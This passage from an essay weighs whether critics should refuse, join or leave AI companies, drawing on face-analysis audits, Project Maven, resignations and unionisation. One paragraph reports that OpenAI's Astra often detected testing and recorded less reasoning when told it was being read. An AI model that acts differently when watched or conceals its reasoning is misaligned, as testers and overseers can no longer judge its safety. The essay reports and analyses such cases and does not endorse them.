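Mowshowitz writes, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway, because anyone taking part in something harmful could say the same.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna refuse to take part for almost the opposite reason. Bender, a linguist, co-wrote the paper that led to Google's break with Timnit Gebru, and Hanna, a sociologist, resigned from Google's Ethical AI team in 2022. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term for automation that makes jobs and public services worse, and that predictions of doom promote the product as effectively as utopian promises do. They recommend asking awkward questions, mocking inflated claims and refusing to use the products. Their low opinion of what the technology can do looks increasingly wrong, but their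 objection to who gains and loses from it does not depend on that opinion.

Refusal has had practical results when the people refusing could bargain. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI, although the strike did not change any AI model.

Refusers also worry about how a company might use a critic's name. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming can become "security theater", and a company can advertise outside tests regardless of what the testers concluded. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released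 it anyway. If they had refused to take part, OpenAI would have had less testing to cite, but the public would not have learned that the tests were inconclusive.

### What happened after a public audit of face analysis

The best evidence for outside pressure is now historical. It concerns products from 2017 and 2018, when several companies sold software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of these products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They named the companies and published the error rates by sex and skin tone.

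Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. They reported these results for darker-skinned women in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
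| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |

All five products made mistakes on fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men in 2018, so the two new companies' products could do the task, but they failed on the group that the first audit had drawn attention to.

The comparison is informative because all five companies sold a similar product in the same period. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so their progress can only be estimated. IBM, which improved least of the three companies in the first audit, roughly halved its error rate. To have done the same, Amazon would have had to start at about 63 per cent, which is worse than chance, and Kairos at 45 per cent, well above any of the three. Either is therefore unlikely to have improved as much as the companies that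 the audit named.

Other explanations remain possible. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the three companies at random, and large companies such as Microsoft and IBM may already have been working on the problem. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used and could have improved their products mainly on those. Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Five companies are also too few for much statistical confidence.

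The second test also provided a check on IBM's own figures. IBM had announced that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 3.5 per cent in its own test on a similar set of photographs. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers above a high level of confidence, which may explain much of the difference, but a customer using the ordinary settings would have had the higher error rate.

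The audit reached the fourth of the five steps from a reported flaw to less harm, because outsiders confirmed that the repaired products worked better. Nobody measured whether fewer people were harmed. More accurate face analysis could do more harm if the police used it for surveillance, which is why some critics wanted companies to stop selling it rather than improve it. In June 2020 IBM abandoned general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both decisions came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause.

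This success was also partly the work of an insider, since Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when she helped carry out the first audit. The conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could pay to use the software, the researchers and companies agreed on the correct answer for each photograph, and the companies could improve their products by training them on more varied faces. An outsider who wants to know whether a company's agents are weakening its internal safeguards has none of these advantages.

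### Do insiders change decisions?

Staff protests in 2018 changed Google's decision on Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it then promised not to develop AI for weapons. The employees had no power to make that promise permanent, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

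OpenAI's staff have also had some success. Their test results led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding how good Astra was at hacking. The pause was expensive, and outsiders could not have prompted it because they did not know about the results. The counterexamples are the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite its testers' unease, and the release of Astra itself.

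The public record probably makes insiders look less effective than they are, because people who fail to change a decision may resign and explain why, but those who succeed usually stay and are bound by confidentiality. Robinson's account of his failure appeared in a national magazine. A colleague who persuaded a manager to delay a launch would have no reason to write about it and might lose their job if they did.

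A log of objections would help to settle whether critics should work inside AI companies. A company could record every serious safety objection that staff make before a launch, who made it and what managers did next, and let an embedded evaluator check the entries against internal messages. The evaluator would also need to record how much delay or expense each change involved. If managers often made changes that were slow or expensive, as well as quick and inexpensive ones, that would be a good argument for staying.

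### Does joining soften critics?

Critics can be co-opted, or weakened by being drawn into the organisation they criticise, without changing their minds about the danger. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander argues that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than academics or former employees. He cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which about half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He argues from this similarity that the companies are not inventing the danger to promote their products. It also suggests that being paid by Anthropic does not stop people from believing that AI could kill everyone, as Hubinger's public statements confirm.

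But comparing groups at one moment cannot show whether joining changed anyone. Suppose people who join a company put the risk at 30 per cent when they arrive and at 20 per cent two years later, while academics stay at 20 per cent throughout. A survey taken after two years would find no difference, even though joining had lowered the employees' estimate by a third.

People may also soften in what they are willing to do. Coxon described resignation at Anthropic, where people accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there until February 2026, wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both left still concerned about AI, so their accounts are more useful as evidence about the colleagues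 who stayed, who have not had the same opportunity to describe themselves.

Money may also influence employees' judgement, since many own shares and could lose money if a product is delayed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. People who stay may be right that their shares do not affect their judgement, but it is hard for them to know. Bengio admits that he believed what he needed to in order to keep doing the work he loved. He was a professor at the time, which suggests that attachment to the work can have this effect without shares or a company salary.

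Researchers could test whether joining an AI company softens critics' views by questioning safety specialists before they take a job, every year afterwards and when they leave. People who received an offer and declined it would make the fairest comparison group. Specific questions, such as whether the company should have released a particular model, would be more useful than general ones about extinction.

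### Does safety work speed up development?

A method that makes a model safer may also make it easier to sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others published a way to train AI systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour, partly because they wanted AI to pursue aims that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied it to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out at the end of that year and set off the current AI race.

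Christiano has argued that the method did little to speed things up, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. He may be right, but his argument is as hard to check as the similar one that staff give for not resigning.

A safety team can make every model safer and still increase the expected number of accidents if its work modestly speeds up releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company releases four models a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.04 a year. A safety team then cuts the chance to 0.9 per cent per model. If the company still releases four models a year, the expected number falls to 0.036. If the team's work also makes models easier to finish and the company releases five a year, the number rises to 0.045.

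The calculation would be different for research that helps only with safety, such as a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. Bengio's advice to leave therefore applies more strongly to people whose work goes directly into the next product than to those who study its dangers. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his departure took nothing away from Anthropic's safety work.

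A company could test this by listing its safety team's main results each year and asking independent engineers how much each one had reduced the time or computing power needed for the next model. The engineers would have to guess what would have happened without each result, but they would guess better than people who know nothing about the work.

### Does a departure cost the company anything?

Coxon's resignation attracted attention. Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for slower progress, and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls Coxon's exit the tipping point for the many people who then said publicly what they had thought privately.

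The order of events fits that account, but there were other pressures too. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published its investigation less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. Amodei may well have been working on the essay already.

Earlier departures achieved much less. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had led a team preparing for superintelligence, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left by that August. OpenAI remained a leading developer, with fewer of the people most worried about its work. In February 2026 Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on OpenAI's follow-up study of public input, left OpenAI, but neither departure set off anything like September's reaction. Hitzig objected on social grounds, fearing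 that advertising would create an incentive to use ChatGPT to exploit what people confide in it, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

One difference in September was that important colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Without them, Anthropic could more easily have treated him as one unhappy employee. The people who stayed therefore helped give his resignation its effect, which also depended on his having joined in the first place. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them without such credentials.

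Publicity also brings opponents. After the resignation, X users began accusing former employees and others who warn about AI of running a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, finds that industry insiders and political groups helped spread these accusations, and that they have influenced politicians and the White House. He accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

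A departure may hurt a company's recruitment more than its reputation. Experienced researchers were reportedly earning as much as $10 million in 2024, when Leike moved to Anthropic to do much the same job. An article in Fortune (2024) took his move as a sign that a commitment to safety could help a company attract staff. If so, a resignation in protest hurts the employer, but it may also move talent to a competitor. A group of OpenAI employees who left over how the company was run founded Anthropic, adding another company to the race. Bengio avoids this problem by asking people to leave all the frontier companies at once.

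Companies can measure how a departure affects hiring and retention because they know how many candidates accept their offers and how many staff leave each month. If acceptances at Anthropic and OpenAI fell after September 2026 but held steady at developers that Coxon had not criticised, the resignation probably hurt the two companies' recruitment. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to publish these figures, although recruiters might be able to estimate them.

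Employees can threaten to resign more than once, but they lose that threat when they leave. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander suggests that those who stay should organise. American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and he thinks skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate even where the law did not require it. Staff at OpenAI could refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and staff at Anthropic could promise to refuse as well, so that neither company would fall behind the other.

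Alexander admits that such a deal might be legally borderline, and it would not bind Meta or Chinese developers. It also depends on researchers being hard to replace. He warns that AI could begin to do their work as soon as 2027, after which threatening to leave would give them much less leverage.
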